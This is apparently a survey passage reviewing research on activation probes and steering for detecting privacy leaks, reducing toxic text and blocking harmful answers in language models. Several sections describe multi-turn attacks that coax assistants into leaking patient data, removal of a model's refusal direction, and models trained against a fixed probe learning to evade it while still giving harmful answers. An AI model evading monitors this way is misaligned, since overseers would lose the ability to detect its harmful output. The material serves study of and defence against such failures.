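How the detector combined tokens mattered far more. On the 30% split with the largest model, averaging over the whole passage gave 93% accuracy, compared with 63% for the last token alone. One possible reason is that the average reveals which book the passage comes from. Zhang and colleagues split their data at random, so passages from the same book could appear in both training and test sets, and the classifier may partly have learned which books a model has memorised. Accuracy also varied with the wording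 of the instruction to continue the text, ranging from 63% to 85% across three wordings on the same split.

The researchers tried books published in 2025, after the model's training data ended, and found an average Rouge-L overlap of 0.11, with no passage above 0.20. This left no copying to detect, so they couldn't construct a new test of accuracy. They could still have measured the detector's false-positive rate on unfamiliar books by counting how many of these passages it flagged, but they report only the overlap scores. Detection was less accurate in a separate experiment on copied plots and characters, where the wording differs from the book's.

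### Data given to the wrong person

Most research on contextual leakage uses contextual integrity, a theory the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. It treats privacy as the appropriate flow of information, so a flow is a violation if it breaks the norms of the setting the information came from. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) lists the five parameters that describe a flow: the sender, the recipient, the data subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (how and why the sender may share it).

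Wang, Xiong and Shu (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*, give the example of a doctor who discusses Alex's depression with a specialist to plan treatment. If the doctor tells friends about the depression at a dinner party, the sender, subject and information are the same, but the disclosure is wrong because the recipient and purpose have changed. A filter that looks for medical terms would treat both cases alike.

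An AI assistant that handles someone's email or medical file has permission to read the data, but as *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) points out, that isn't permission to pass them on. A courier needs the user's postal address, but a product-support service probably doesn't. In the tests of *Capable but Careless* (2026), an assistant succeeds only if it shares what the task requires and withholds the rest, so refusing to share anything also counts as failure.

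Wang and colleagues looked for these norms in the activations of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They wrote 500 pairs of scenarios like the one about Alex, asked each model whether the practice was acceptable, and trained a linear probe on the last token's activations. At the best layer, the probe separated the two kinds of scenario perfectly. It reached an AUROC of up to 0.84 on ConfAIde, an existing benchmark. Yet in 270 of ConfAIde's conversation scenarios, where the same models had to keep a secret, they revealed it 24% to 39% of the time.

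The researchers conclude that models encode the norm but don't act on it. Another possible explanation is that a model encodes the norm only when someone asks about it. The probe's prompts were explicit requests for a judgement about privacy, whereas the conversations only called for a natural reply.

Wang and colleagues also argue that no single direction captures contextual privacy. They took the differences between paired activations and found the direction along which these differences vary most. On ConfAIde, this direction had an AUROC of 0.43, while three such directions together reached 0.77. But the linear probe also relies on a single direction, its list of weights w, and did better than all three. The experiment therefore shows only that the direction of greatest variation isn't the most useful one. A more informative finding is that directions that identified the recipient, the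 type of information or the transmission principle were useless for identifying the other two. The models thus seem to encode these parts of a situation separately.

### Detecting attempts to obtain private data

In *NEUROFILTER*, Das and Fioretto (2026) built a detector to protect assistants that hold personal data. In their main scenario, an assistant with access to a patient's file answers questions from an insurance agent processing a claim. A written rule allows it to disclose only the patient's name, age, gender, policy details, current conditions and latest hospital visit. In a second scenario, an assistant arranges an interview and may reveal only the free slots in a calendar.

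The labels record the user's intent. A request for forbidden data counts as an attack even if the assistant would have refused it, so the detector predicts intent, not whether anything leaked. It also isn't built to catch leaks that no one asked for, and *PrivacyFlow* describes several of these. An assistant may include more detail than the task needs, write a private fact into a calendar entry that a whole group can read, or give a recipient enough context to infer private information.

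For single messages, NeuroFilter is an ordinary linear probe on the last token of the prompt. The insurance data contains 40 attacks, ten for each of four forbidden items, produced by a program that rewrites attacks until they get past a model's refusals. It also contains 40 harmless prompts in a matching style. Pairing these 80 prompts with 200 invented patient files gave 16,000 cases, 70% of which were used for training. With Qwen2.5-7B, the probe made no errors on the remaining 30%.

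That result is weaker than it looks. No pair of prompt and file appeared in both the training and test sets, but the same prompt could appear in both with different files. Under a random split, each of the 80 prompts would occur about 140 times in training. The probe may have recognised them, so the test is weak evidence of how well it detects attacks with new wording. The person asking is also always an insurance agent, so the forbidden topics never change. A probe can then succeed by detecting questions about, say, earlier illnesses, without using information about the recipient. A harder test would include the same questions from the patient's own doctor, who is allowed to have the answers.

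### Following a conversation

An attacker can also spread an attack over several messages, each of which looks harmless. Das and Fioretto therefore measure how the activation changes from one turn to the next, which they call activation velocity:

v_t = a_t − a_(t−1)

Here a_t is the activation after the model has processed the conversation up to turn t. They train a linear probe on these changes, which gives a list of weights w, and then keep a running sum:

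C_t = w · v_1 + w · v_2 + … + w · v_t

The system flags the conversation when C_t exceeds a threshold. In an invented example with only two numbers per activation, let w = (2, −1), let the starting activation be (1, 1), and set the threshold at 2:

| Turn | Subject of the insurance agent's question | Activation | Change | w · change | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The latest hospital visit | (1.2, 1.1) | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
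| 2 | Whether the doctors had expected the problem | (1.6, 0.9) | (0.4, −0.2) | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 3 | Which earlier illness had made them expect it | (2.1, 0.8) | (0.5, −0.1) | 1.1 | 2.4 |

No single step comes near the threshold, but the sum passes it at the third turn.

Despite the name "velocity", the detector's score depends only on the first and current activations. Adding up the changes cancels all the activations in between, leaving C_t = w · (a_t − a_0). In the example, the total change is (1.1, −0.2), so the score is 2 × 1.1 + 0.2 = 2.4. The method differs from an ordinary probe mainly in how it learns w. A probe that the researchers trained on the total displacement performed about as well. It missed two attacks of an unfamiliar type that NeuroFilter caught, but avoided one false alarm that NeuroFilter raised.

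The main comparison is with Llama Guard 4 and an "agentic firewall", a set of filters that use a language model to screen an assistant's inputs, data and outputs. Both had access to the privacy rule.

| Test | Detector | Attacks missed | Cost to harmless use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages (Qwen2.5-7B) | NeuroFilter | 0% | 0% flagged |
| Single messages (Qwen2.5-7B) | Llama Guard 4 | 0% | 75.69% flagged |
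| Conversations (Qwen2.5-32B) | NeuroFilter | 0% | 0.05% flagged, as reported |
| Conversations (Qwen2.5-32B) | Llama Guard 4 | 65% | 100% flagged |
| Conversations (Qwen2.5-32B) | Agentic firewall | 2.5% | 100% of tasks failed |

The firewall's 100% is the share of claims that the assistant could no longer complete, not a false-positive rate. The firewall's data filter had removed details that the insurance agent legitimately needed. Llama Guard did worse than chance on conversations, since it flagged every harmless one but only 35% of the attacks. This may be because an honest insurance agent asks openly about medical details, while an attacker asks about them indirectly.

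NeuroFilter's own figures for conversations come from a test on only 40 conversations. The researchers generated 80, each 20 turns long, and used the other half for training. One false alarm among 40 would be a rate of 2.5%, so the reported false alarm rate of 0.05% can't be a share of test conversations. It may be a proportion printed as a percentage, which would make it 5%. Even if all 40 conversations had been attacks and the detector had caught every one, its true miss rate could still be about 7%. Ten repeated splits gave similar results, with the detector flagging every attack within two to four turns, but they all used the same 80 conversations.

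Tests with other attack programs are better evidence. Das and Fioretto ran three of them live against assistants protected by the detector. With the threshold chosen on the original conversations, the detector took up to seven turns to catch all the attacks. With a threshold of zero, it caught every attack by two of the programs within five turns, although one harmless conversation with GPT-OSS-20B stayed flagged for longer. They also tested 450 conversations that split up requests for hate speech, criminal advice and other harmful material, and 450 harmless ones. Accuracy peaked at just over 90%, and they suggest training a separate probe for each kind of harm.

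NeuroFilter was much faster in ordinary use, adding 0.06 milliseconds per turn, compared with 379 for Llama Guard and 2,820 for the firewall. But it took longer than Llama Guard to stop an attack (632 milliseconds against 549), because the 32-billion-parameter assistant has to process the message first. The probes also depend on the exact model. Those trained on the base version of Qwen2.5-7B lost accuracy at most layers when applied to the instruction-tuned version.

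### A separate direction for each rule

Das and Fioretto tested whether a general signal of harmfulness is enough to detect privacy violations. They trained a probe on 2,000 jailbreak prompts and 2,000 harmless ones, then ran it on the insurance requests. With GPT-OSS-20B, its accuracy did not exceed 65% at any layer. They also compared the insurance and scheduling probes. In Qwen2.5-32B, the two probes' directions were nearly orthogonal, with an average cosine similarity of 0 across the layers. They conclude that there is no universal direction for privacy violations and that each setting needs its own probe.

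The jailbreak result supports this more strongly than the cosine does. Activations in this model have 5,120 numbers, so two directions chosen at random usually have a cosine within 0.03 of zero. A cosine near zero therefore means that the two probes are no more similar than random directions, but it doesn't measure how well the insurance probe would do on scheduling requests. The difference is also unsurprising if the probes mostly detect topics, since past illnesses and busy calendar slots are very different subjects.

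Their last experiment fits that reading. They trained a separate probe for each forbidden item, using prompts that ask for it and general prompts that don't, and combined the probes in a weighted sum. On the insurance data, the combination was over 93.5% accurate at most of the later layers and 98.2% at the best one. An operator could therefore keep a set of probes that detect topics such as diagnoses and past treatments, and choose the probes for the topics that a given recipient's rule forbids. This would make the method easier to extend to new settings, but someone would still have to write down who may receive what.

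### Secrets that affect unrelated outputs

*LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* (Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can leak a secret through text in which a reader couldn't find it. The methods above all assume that a reader could find the leak. The researchers put a short numeric secret in a model's context, told the model not to reveal it, and gave it an unrelated task. Everything in the context influences the probabilities of the next token, so the secret slightly changed which answers the model tended to give. An observer with access to the model's weights could often detect this change statistically, and sometimes recover the secret from multiple outputs.

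Filtering out every output that contained the secret or something close to it did not remove the effect. Stricter instructions, including a warning that someone would check for leaks, weakened the effect but didn't eliminate it. The experiments cover only short numbers and numeric tasks. The effect was also much harder to detect with a model other than the one that produced the outputs.

Bhardwaj and colleagues found that linear probes on Qwen3-8B's activations could recover the first digit of the secret with 97.8% accuracy and averaged about 80% over all the digits, where guessing would give 10%. Such probes don't offer an easy remedy for leaks, because the secret is readable whenever it is in the model's context, whether or not a given answer reveals it. An alarm based on one would go off throughout the conversation. Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend keeping passwords and sensitive records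 out of any context from which a model writes text for outsiders.

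## Experiments that detect and reduce toxic text

Toxicity is easier to study than privacy leakage because it usually shows in the wording, so a text classifier can score thousands of outputs with little compute. Besides training a probe, researchers can therefore locate a signal for toxicity in a model, change it, and measure whether the model then writes less toxic text. The weakness of this approach is its reliance on the classifier, which often supplies both the training labels and the final score.

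### Labelling toxic text

Many of the prompts come from two collections, RealToxicityPrompts and Civil Comments. RealToxicityPrompts contains sentence openings for a model to continue, such as "So, I'm starting to think she's full". Researchers often test on its "challenge" set, 1,199 openings that tend to lead to very toxic continuations. Civil Comments contains about two million public comments from online discussions.

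In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) had Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training, reply to toxic comments from Civil Comments. A classifier based on the language model RoBERTa scored each reply from 0 to 1, and replies with a score of 0.5 or more became the toxic examples. They averaged the activations over each reply's tokens and trained ten linear probes, each on a different set of 500 replies. The average cosine similarity between the probes' weights was only 0.25, which suggests that quite different directions can separate toxic replies from harmless ones even within one dataset.

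An average over a whole reply doesn't show which words made it toxic. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, trace the score to single tokens. They let a model continue a prompt, score the continuation y, then remove one token at a time and score the rest again. A token counts as toxic if

s(y) − s(y without the token) ≥ 0.5

If a continuation scores 0.93, but 0.20 without a particular swear word, the drop is 0.73 and the word counts as toxic. But a continuation with two swear words may still score about 0.9 with either one removed, and then neither word counts as toxic. A continuation that scores below 0.5 can't yield any toxic tokens, so mild or indirect hostility never enters the data.

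The probe picks up the classifier's systematic errors, while random errors partly cancel out over many examples. If the classifier scores friendly swearing as toxic, the probe will partly learn a direction for swearing, and an intervention along that direction will remove friendly swearing too. A final test with the same classifier will count this as an improvement. Hostile text without rude words can cause the opposite error. If the classifier scores it as non-toxic, the probe learns to ignore it and the final test misses it. Singh and colleagues use one classifier to label tokens and another, Detoxify, to score the results, which helps only where the two make different mistakes.

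In *CausalDetox*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead take their labels from pairs of sentences. They had the language model Vicuna-13B write toxic and polite versions of sentences from two hate-speech datasets, ToxiGen and ImplicitHate. They also used ParaDetox, a dataset in which people wrote harmless versions of toxic sentences. Pairing keeps the topic roughly constant, so a probe can't succeed just by recognising topics that attract abuse. The Vicuna pairs still differ in more than toxicity, because the instruction for the harmless version asked for politeness.

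### Toxicity vectors in GPT-2

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) is an influential early study of where toxicity is represented in a model. The researchers trained a linear probe on the last layer of GPT-2 medium, using 561,808 labelled comments, and it was 94% accurate. They then searched the model's feed-forward blocks, which add fixed vectors to the residual stream in varying amounts, for vectors similar to the probe's direction. Several of these raised the probability of swear words and insults. Subtracting the probe's direction or one of the vectors from the last layer lowered average toxicity on the challenge prompts from 0.453 to between 0.245 and 0.305. Training with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected texts, lowered it to 0.208. DPO barely changed the toxic vectors, but it made small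 changes throughout the model that together moved its activations away from the region that triggers them. When the researchers multiplied by ten the weights that trigger seven of the vectors, toxicity returned to 0.458.

### Choosing and shifting attention heads

CausalDetox intervenes in the attention blocks. Each block consists of several heads, which gather information from earlier tokens separately and each produce a vector of their own. A model with 7 or 8 billion parameters typically has about 1,000 heads. An earlier method, inference-time intervention, trains a probe on every head and shifts the heads whose probes are most accurate. A head can carry information about toxicity without contributing to toxic output, however, so Wang and colleagues rank heads by an estimate of the probability of necessity and sufficiency:

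PNS = P(the text is toxic with the feature present, and harmless with it absent)

An experiment might run 100 prompts twice, once with a feature switched on and once with it off. If 30 prompts give toxic text only when the feature is on, the probability is 0.3. Prompts that give toxic text both times don't count towards it.

The ranking doesn't involve switching heads on and off. It uses a lower bound on the logarithm of this probability, which the researchers compute from recorded activations:

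1. Record the output z of every head on toxic and harmless texts.
2. Train a network to compress the outputs of all heads into 32 numbers, c. These should capture what the heads have in common, such as the topic and style of the text.
3. For each head, fit a linear model that predicts the toxicity label from both: β₀ + β · z + γ · c.
4. For each text i, compute a_i = β · (z_i − mean z), the head's own contribution to the prediction, and b_i = γ · (c_i − mean c), the contribution of the shared context.
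5. Give the head the score (1/2σ²) Σ (a_i² + 2a_i b_i), where σ² is the variance of the linear model's errors, and keep the heads with the highest scores.

The score still measures association, corrected for context. It is causal only if c captures everything that influences both the head and the label, and the researchers say they don't claim full causal identification.

During generation, the method shifts each chosen head:

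z′ = z + ασv

Here v is the average difference between the head's output on harmless and on toxic sentences, σ is the spread of its outputs along that direction, and α sets the strength. This is the usual steering formula applied to single heads. The main tests used α = 5 and between 5 and 36 heads, depending on the model. On ParaDetox, the average Detoxify scores were:

| Model | Unchanged | Heads chosen by probe accuracy | Heads chosen by causal score |
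|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.475 | 0.379 | 0.364 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.387 | 0.358 | 0.348 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.310 | 0.283 | 0.248 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.456 | 0.435 | 0.381 |

The causal score did better for all four models and on the two hate-speech datasets, but its advantage for LLaMA and Vicuna is no larger than the reported variation between runs. The method may also work less well on larger models. In a check on Vicuna-13B, four settings barely changed toxicity, from 0.213 to between 0.204 and 0.215.

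A second version adapts v to the prompt. It finds the stored sentence pairs closest to the prompt in activation space, averages their differences with more weight on the closest, and mixes the result with the general v in a ratio of three to one. With LLaMA-3-8B on ToxiGen, this lowered toxicity from 0.250 to 0.173, while the fixed shift lowered it to 0.183.

Two control experiments tested whether the choice of heads matters. In the first, applying the adapted shift to random heads lowered toxicity by only 2%, compared with 31% for the chosen heads. In the second, the researchers disabled heads without steering. Disabling the 36 heads with the highest causal scores lowered toxicity by 16%, whereas disabling the 36 with the most accurate probes lowered it by 4% and more than doubled the perplexity. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model, and a rise usually means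 less natural writing. These results suggest that heads with high causal scores contribute more to toxic output, but most of the toxicity remained without them, so they are hardly necessary for it in the ordinary sense.

A third control is hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues shuffled the harmless sentences among the pairs before computing the adapted shift, and toxicity returned to 0.248, almost the level of the unchanged model. They conclude that each toxic sentence must be paired with its own harmless version. But an average of differences doesn't depend on how the sentences are paired, so shuffling within the retrieved group should have changed almost nothing. The shuffle may have brought in harmless sentences on other topics, in which case it didn't test the effect of pairing alone.

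On ParaDetox, shifting the heads chosen by causal score raised perplexity by 0.4 to 1.1, from starting values of 9 to 13. These shifts also lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 3.5 to 5.5 percentage points. LLaMA-3-8B's accuracy, for example, fell from 51.4% to 46.7%. The average time per answer doubled, from 1.35 to 2.72 seconds.

### Removing a toxic subspace

Singh and colleagues intervene at the last layer, just before the model chooses a word. They collect continuations of 2,000 toxic prompts and find the toxic tokens by the removal test described above. For each toxic token y, they compute the gradient

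g = ∇_h log p(y | h)

where h is the last-layer activation from which the model produced the token. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to h would raise the token's probability fastest. They scale all the gradients to length 1, stack them into a matrix and apply singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding the directions that account for most of the variation in a set of vectors. The top 1,024 directions define the toxic subspace. At each step of generation, the method then computes

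h′ = h − βPh

where Ph is the part of h that lies in the subspace and β is the share of it to remove. If the subspace consisted of the first two numbers of a three-number activation, β = 0.5 would turn (4, 2, 3) into (2, 1, 3).

Each word has its own vector u in the matrix that turns h into word scores. The gradient for a toxic token is then essentially

g = u_y − Σ p_w u_w

which is the token's own vector minus the average vector of all words, weighted by their current probabilities. The subspace thus consists largely of directions for particular swear words and insults. This makes the method closer to lowering the scores of a list of words than its description as a search for hidden toxic patterns suggests.

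The results on the challenge prompts, with toxicity as an average Detoxify score in percent and perplexity on Wikipedia text, were:

| Model | Toxicity before | Toxicity after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 50.4 | 31.4 | 7.7 | 9.2 |
| Mistral-7B-SFT | 39.3 | 25.9 | 9.0 | 12.2 |
| GPT-J-6B | 50.9 | 36.2 | 13.4 | 15.3 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 54.3 | 53.9 | 30.0 | 30.2 |

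Singh and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 Medium barely changed because small models lack the capacity for this kind of control. However, in their comparison, an earlier subspace method, DETOX, cut the same model's toxicity to 24.5. A simpler explanation is that GPT-2 Medium's activations have only 1,024 dimensions. If the gradients supply 1,024 independent directions, the "toxic subspace" is the whole space, and the projection Ph equals h. With the β of 0.1 used for this model, the method would then multiply every activation by 0.9, which removes nothing specific to toxicity. In Mistral-7B, 1,024 directions would span only a quarter of the 4,096 dimensions.

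The average score on seven tests of reading, common sense and school science changed by less than half a point for every model. These tests are multiple choice, so they might not reveal a decline in free writing, and the rise in perplexity suggests there was one. The added computing time was small, about 3% per token for Mistral-7B.

Singh and colleagues also tried removing the subspace only when a probe on the last layer predicted that the next token would be toxic. With Mistral-7B, this lowered toxicity to 28.6 and raised perplexity only to 8.6, both better results than removing it at every token.

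### Interpreting a lower toxicity score

Changing an activation and then examining the text can show that the model uses the part that was changed, which a probe's accuracy cannot show. How much more the experiment reveals depends on where the change happens. A change at the last layer acts directly on the word scores, so it would lower toxicity even if the rest of the model had no general representation of insults or threats. Disabling heads in earlier layers is more informative because the remaining layers must then run without something the model normally computes. Large shifts are harder to interpret because they can create activations that never occur in ordinary use.

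A toxicity classifier's score can also fall because the text stops making sense. When Wang and colleagues shifted 72 heads of LLaMA-3-8B with α = 10, toxicity on ParaDetox fell from 0.475 to 0.011, but perplexity more than doubled, and GPT-4o-mini rated the outputs' fluency at an average of 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 2. Milder interventions can have similar effects in individual cases. After subspace removal, Mistral-7B continued one insulting prompt with the word "gun" and a remark about disliking curse words. The Detoxify score fell from nearly 1 for the original to 0.04, but the new continuation barely follows from the prompt.

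A lower toxicity score may also reflect only a change in vocabulary. In one example from Lee and colleagues, GPT-2 continued "Holy" with a swear word and "I'm so glad I got this book". Subtracting a toxic vector replaced the swear word with "Cow", which lowers the score without making anyone safer. A hostile generalisation about immigrants can also lose its slurs and remain hostile. Average scores don't show how often either case occurs, or whether the worst outputs improved as much as the mild ones.

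The choice of classifier also affects the measured toxicity. Lee and colleagues measured GPT-2 medium's toxicity on the challenge prompts at 45.3% with Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, while Singh and colleagues measured 54.3% with Detoxify. Other settings may explain part of this gap, but it is larger than many of the differences between competing methods.

Human ratings could settle some of these questions, but few studies include them. For CausalDetox, two of the researchers rated 60 outputs per method without knowing which method had produced them. The average toxicity rating fell from 0.240 to 0.184, a difference of three or four outputs. The classifier's ratings also fell, but 60 outputs per method are too few to show much about polite or indirect hostility.

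### Training against a probe

A developer can also train the model to get low scores from a probe, instead of changing the model's activations each time it runs. The model may then learn to avoid detection while behaving as before, and developers would lose a useful monitor. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz has called training on such tools "the most forbidden technique".

Wehner and Fritz tested two ways of doing this on toxicity. In the first, they trained Gemma-3-1B to imitate 10,000 toxic comments and added the probe's score to the usual training loss:

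loss = language-modelling loss + λ · probe score

They wanted the model to learn from unfiltered text without becoming as toxic as that text. They kept the probe fixed and set λ to 1. On 100 prompts, the share of toxic replies rose from 22% to 38% with ordinary training and to 35% with the added term, a difference of three replies between the two methods.

In the second experiment, the model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 prompts. For each prompt, the probe picked the least toxic reply as the preferred text for DPO and the most toxic as the rejected text. The share of toxic replies fell from 23% to 14% with one probe and to 15% with the average of ten probes. It fell to 11% when the RoBERTa classifier picked the replies, but this comparison favours the classifier because it also scored the final test.

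The researchers then trained new probes on the altered models. The new probes' AUROC was 0.93 after DPO with one probe, 0.99 after DPO with ten, and only 0.77 after DPO with the classifier. Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training with a probe rewards the model for keeping the features that the probe uses. But in this set-up the probe only ranks replies that the original model has already written. The training never adjusts the model directly to lower the probe's score, so the model has little opportunity to learn to evade it. This doesn't explain why DPO with the classifier reduced detectability. The gap may not be reliable, however, because there was only one run per condition and the researchers call the results noisy.

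*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) is a harder test, because its training does adjust the model to lower the score. The study concerns harmful help and dishonesty, not toxicity. For harmful help, the researchers used Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which has no built-in moderation, and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct from which they had removed the tendency to refuse. They trained probes on 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers. At each training step, the model answers 16 prompts, half of them harmful, and the probe gives every token of the answers a score z, with positive values meaning harm. The loss is

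loss = average of max(0, 1 + z) + β · KL

A token with z = 0.4 adds 1.4 to the sum, and one with z = −2 adds nothing. The KL term penalises the model for departing from its original predictions on harmless conversations. The researchers kept the probe fixed in one version and, in another, retrained it after every step on the current model's activations, starting from its previous weights. They also tried 16 probes at once, with a nonlinear step before them, so that the model had to satisfy all 16.

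They measured the result with StrongREJECT, which uses a language model to score how much usable harmful help an answer gives, from 0 to 1. On 40 harmful requests, the averages were:

| Model | Before training | One fixed probe | One updated probe | 16 updated probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3 8B, refusals removed | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.05 |

With the fixed probe, the training loss fell to zero while the model continued to give harmful answers. The activations for harmful and harmless answers had shifted together until both lay on the harmless side of the probe's boundary. The two groups were still separate, so a new probe could tell them apart, but the old one no longer detected the harmful answers. Updating the probe moved the boundary along with the activations and made this kind of evasion harder.

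The updated probes reduced harmful help, but at most 1% of answers were explicit refusals. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, the Llama model gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. Other answers only looked like compliance, such as a program whose key functions don't exist, and a large share, particularly from Mistral, were repetitive or broken text. A near-zero score for harmful help is therefore as ambiguous as a near-zero toxicity score. The models kept at least 95% of their combined performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, so the broken text came mainly in response to harmful requests.

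The results for honesty were cleaner. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B against dishonesty probes and tested it on 100 prompts from MASK, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it states when asked plainly. The share of honest answers rose from 47% to 63% with one probe and to 75% with the best set of 16. The answers remained coherent. For example, the original model agreed to write an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, while a trained model objected that the fossil evidence is overwhelming.

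### Whether probes still work after the training

New linear probes worked about as well on models trained against probes as on the original models. For harmfulness, their AUROC was 0.85 to 0.90 after training against updated probes, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before. For dishonesty, it was 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 before. The researchers conclude that training against probes does not necessarily prevent later monitoring.

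These figures come from fixed collections of labelled text, not from answers that the trained models wrote. They show that a trained model still represents the difference between harmful and harmless text when reading it, but not that a probe would detect the harmful answers the model still gives, which a monitor would have to do. On examples from MASK, a dishonesty probe had an AUROC of only 0.73 before training and 0.69 to 0.72 afterwards.

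The results also apply to new probes, and a developer who kept using the old one could be misled. Wehner and Fritz found a milder form of this problem after adding the probe's score to the training loss. The original probe's AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.97 to 0.94, and they believe the scores of toxic and harmless replies had mostly dropped together. If so, the probe still usually ranks toxic replies above harmless ones, but the old threshold misses toxic replies.

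The change in behaviour can also be fragile. The 2026 study fine-tuned its Llama models on 400 harmless conversations. The score for harmful help rose from 0.09 to 0.83 for the model trained against 16 updated probes, while the standard Llama 3 8B Instruct, with its ordinary safety training, stayed near 0.12. Yet an attack that removes a model's refusal direction had raised the probe-trained model's score by only 0.04, compared with 0.67 for the standard model. One possible explanation, which the study did not test, is that further fine-tuning overrides the small update that probe training made to the model's weights. As with GPT-2's toxic vectors, the training had not removed the model's ability to produce the unwanted text.

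## Experiments that steer or block private and harmful answers

An intervention against toxicity changes how a model writes. An intervention against leaks of personal data has to keep a true fact out of the text, or stop the model from giving any fact of that kind. An intervention against harmful answers should make the model refuse harmful requests but still answer harmless ones that look similar.

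### Privacy neurons

Early work on leaks looked for where a model stores private facts. In *DEPN*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned BERT, a small language model that fills in missing words, on emails made public during an investigation of the energy company Enron. They then searched for the neurons that contribute most to producing private details. Neurons here are the intermediate numbers inside the feed-forward blocks, and BERT-base has about 37,000 of them.

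One way to measure a neuron's contribution is the gradient, which is how fast the probability of the private text rises with the neuron's value. A gradient at a single point can mislead, however. If a phone number already has a probability close to 1, a small change to a neuron makes almost no difference, even if the number would disappear without that neuron. Wu and colleagues therefore raise the neuron in steps from zero to its normal value and add up the gradients along the way:

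attribution = (β/m) × (g_1 + g_2 + … + g_m)

Here β is the neuron's normal value, m is the number of steps (20 in the paper's experiments) and g_j is the gradient at step j. Suppose β is 2 and four steps give gradients of 0.01, 0.12, 0.06 and 0.01. The attribution is 2/4 × 0.20 = 0.10, so the neuron accounts for roughly 10 percentage points of the probability. Using only the last gradient would give 2 points.

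Setting the 200 highest-ranked neurons to zero lowered the "exposure" of 20 memorised phone numbers from 15.74 to 9.78. Each one-point drop in exposure doubles a number's distance from the top of the model's ranked list of candidates, so a true number typically fell about 60 times further down the list. Perplexity on other Enron emails rose only from 3.07 to 3.11. But exposure was just 1.58 in a BERT model that had never seen the emails, so the edited model still ranked the true numbers about 300 times higher than that model did. Differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any one example, lowered exposure to 3.12 but raised perplexity to 5.43.

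### Neurons shared across languages

A model that learned a fact in English can also reveal it when asked in Chinese. Dong, Yang and colleagues tested this in *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-lingual Privacy Leakage via Language-specific and Universal Privacy Neurons* (2025), using 4,434 synthetic texts containing names, jobs, phone numbers and email addresses. They fine-tuned three models on the English texts only, then asked for the data in six languages. Switching off neurons that DEPN had located using English text lowered the leakage score by 23% for English questions, but by only 10% to 14% for the other languages.

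The score is the mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1/rank over the tokens of the true answer. If the three tokens of an answer rank first, second and fourth, the score is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3 = 0.58.

Dong and colleagues repeated the gradient attribution in each language and listed the neurons that scored highly on a large share of the questions. They call neurons on all six lists universal and the rest of each list language-specific, although a neuron on five lists would still count as specific. Llama-3.1-8B had 1,754 universal neurons and between 327 and 412 specific ones per language. Switching off both groups gave these averages over the six languages:

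| Model | Leakage score before | With DEPN | With both groups off | Perplexity before | With both groups off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 22.7 | 25.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 16.9 | 17.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 16.2 | 17.8 |

Switching off only the universal neurons had a larger effect than switching off only the language-specific ones, but there are nearly five times as many universal neurons. Per neuron, the language-specific ones had the larger effect in all three models.

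In a control test, switching off 2,000 random neurons also lowered the score. Averaged over the languages, the drop was 35% to 56% as large as the drop from switching off 2,000 identified neurons, depending on the model. For Japanese questions to Qwen, switching off random neurons lowered the score more. Part of the improvement therefore probably comes from general damage to the model. The score also doesn't measure how many complete phone numbers or addresses the models still gave. A token that drops from first to second place loses half its score, but the model may still produce it when someone asks several times.

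### Suppressing email addresses

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so switching it off can have side effects. Frikha, Ar Razi and colleagues (2025), in *PrivacyScalpel*, try to avoid this with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few learned features:

z = TopK(W_enc(a − b))

â = W_dec z + b

Here a is the activation, z is the list of features and â is the reconstruction, which training makes as close to a as possible. TopK keeps the largest values and sets the rest to zero, so at most 512 of the 65,536 features can be active at once.

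PrivacyScalpel fine-tuned Gemma2-2b and Llama2-7b on the Enron emails. In Gemma, it used layer 9, where a linear probe best recognised texts with email addresses (94.7% accuracy). It then ran 1,538 texts containing addresses through the autoencoder and picked the features with the highest values from the start of each address onwards. While the model writes, the method sets these features to zero for the latest token and converts the result back into an activation. A second version steers the features away from email addresses, using a probe's weights as the direction.

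The test used 13,200 prompts that asked for the addresses of 3,300 people. Frikha and colleagues also applied the same interventions directly to the activations, without the autoencoder. For Gemma, the results were:

| Intervention | Leaks, with autoencoder | Accuracy, with autoencoder | Leaks, without | Accuracy, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.15% | 58.5% | 5.15% | 58.8% |
| 1,000 features or neurons set to zero | 0.03% | 58.3% | 2.83% | 58.1% |
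| 2,000 features or neurons set to zero | 0.01% | 58.1% | 0.01% | 55.4% |
| Strong steering on selected features or neurons | 0.00% | 58.2% | 0.03% | 58.1% |

With Llama2-7b, setting 2,000 features to zero lowered leakage from 2.92% to zero and accuracy from 65.8% to 64.6%.

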